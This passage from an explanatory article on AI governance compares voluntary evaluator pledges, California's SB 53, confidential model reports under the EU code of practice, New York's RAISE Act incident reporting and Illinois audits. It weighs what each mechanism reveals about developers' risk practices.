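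The accord therefore doesn't yet add a separate check. A company that already has evaluators can count them towards its pledge, however narrow their task. The accord is also voluntary, and as Tom's Guide notes, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Outsiders can check whether each signatory has named an auditor, but to learn what the auditor can establish, they would have to read the terms of the engagement, which the company may not publish.

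### Reports and audits required by law

Most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*), though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but the public doesn't see those summaries. Legal requirements like this tend to make developers disclose more than a system card does, but to a smaller audience.

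Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, give the European Commission's AI Office a model report that explains how they assessed a model's risks and why they consider them acceptable. Because the report is confidential, a company can describe its elicitation methods or the weaknesses of a classifier without helping attackers, and the regulator can ask questions if the description lacks detail. Everyone else can infer only that a company that lied in its card would have to repeat the lie to the Commission or hope that nobody compared the two documents. This deters lying somewhat, but it is not evidence about any particular model.

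New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state. These reports could reveal failures during internal use that a company would otherwise leave out of its cards, but not missing safeguards that led to no incident. For example, if OpenAI had left some Astra workloads unmonitored in August and nothing had gone wrong, it would have had no incident to report.

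Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These are well suited to checking documented facts, such as whether the advisory group met before leadership approved a release. They are less suited to checking elicitation, because when an auditor arrives months later, the team may have moved on and the tested version may no longer be running. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on whether auditors compare a company's conduct with its framework or only confirm that the required documents exist. Even a strict audit will come too late to delay a release that broke the rules, though expecting one gives a company a reason to keep better records.
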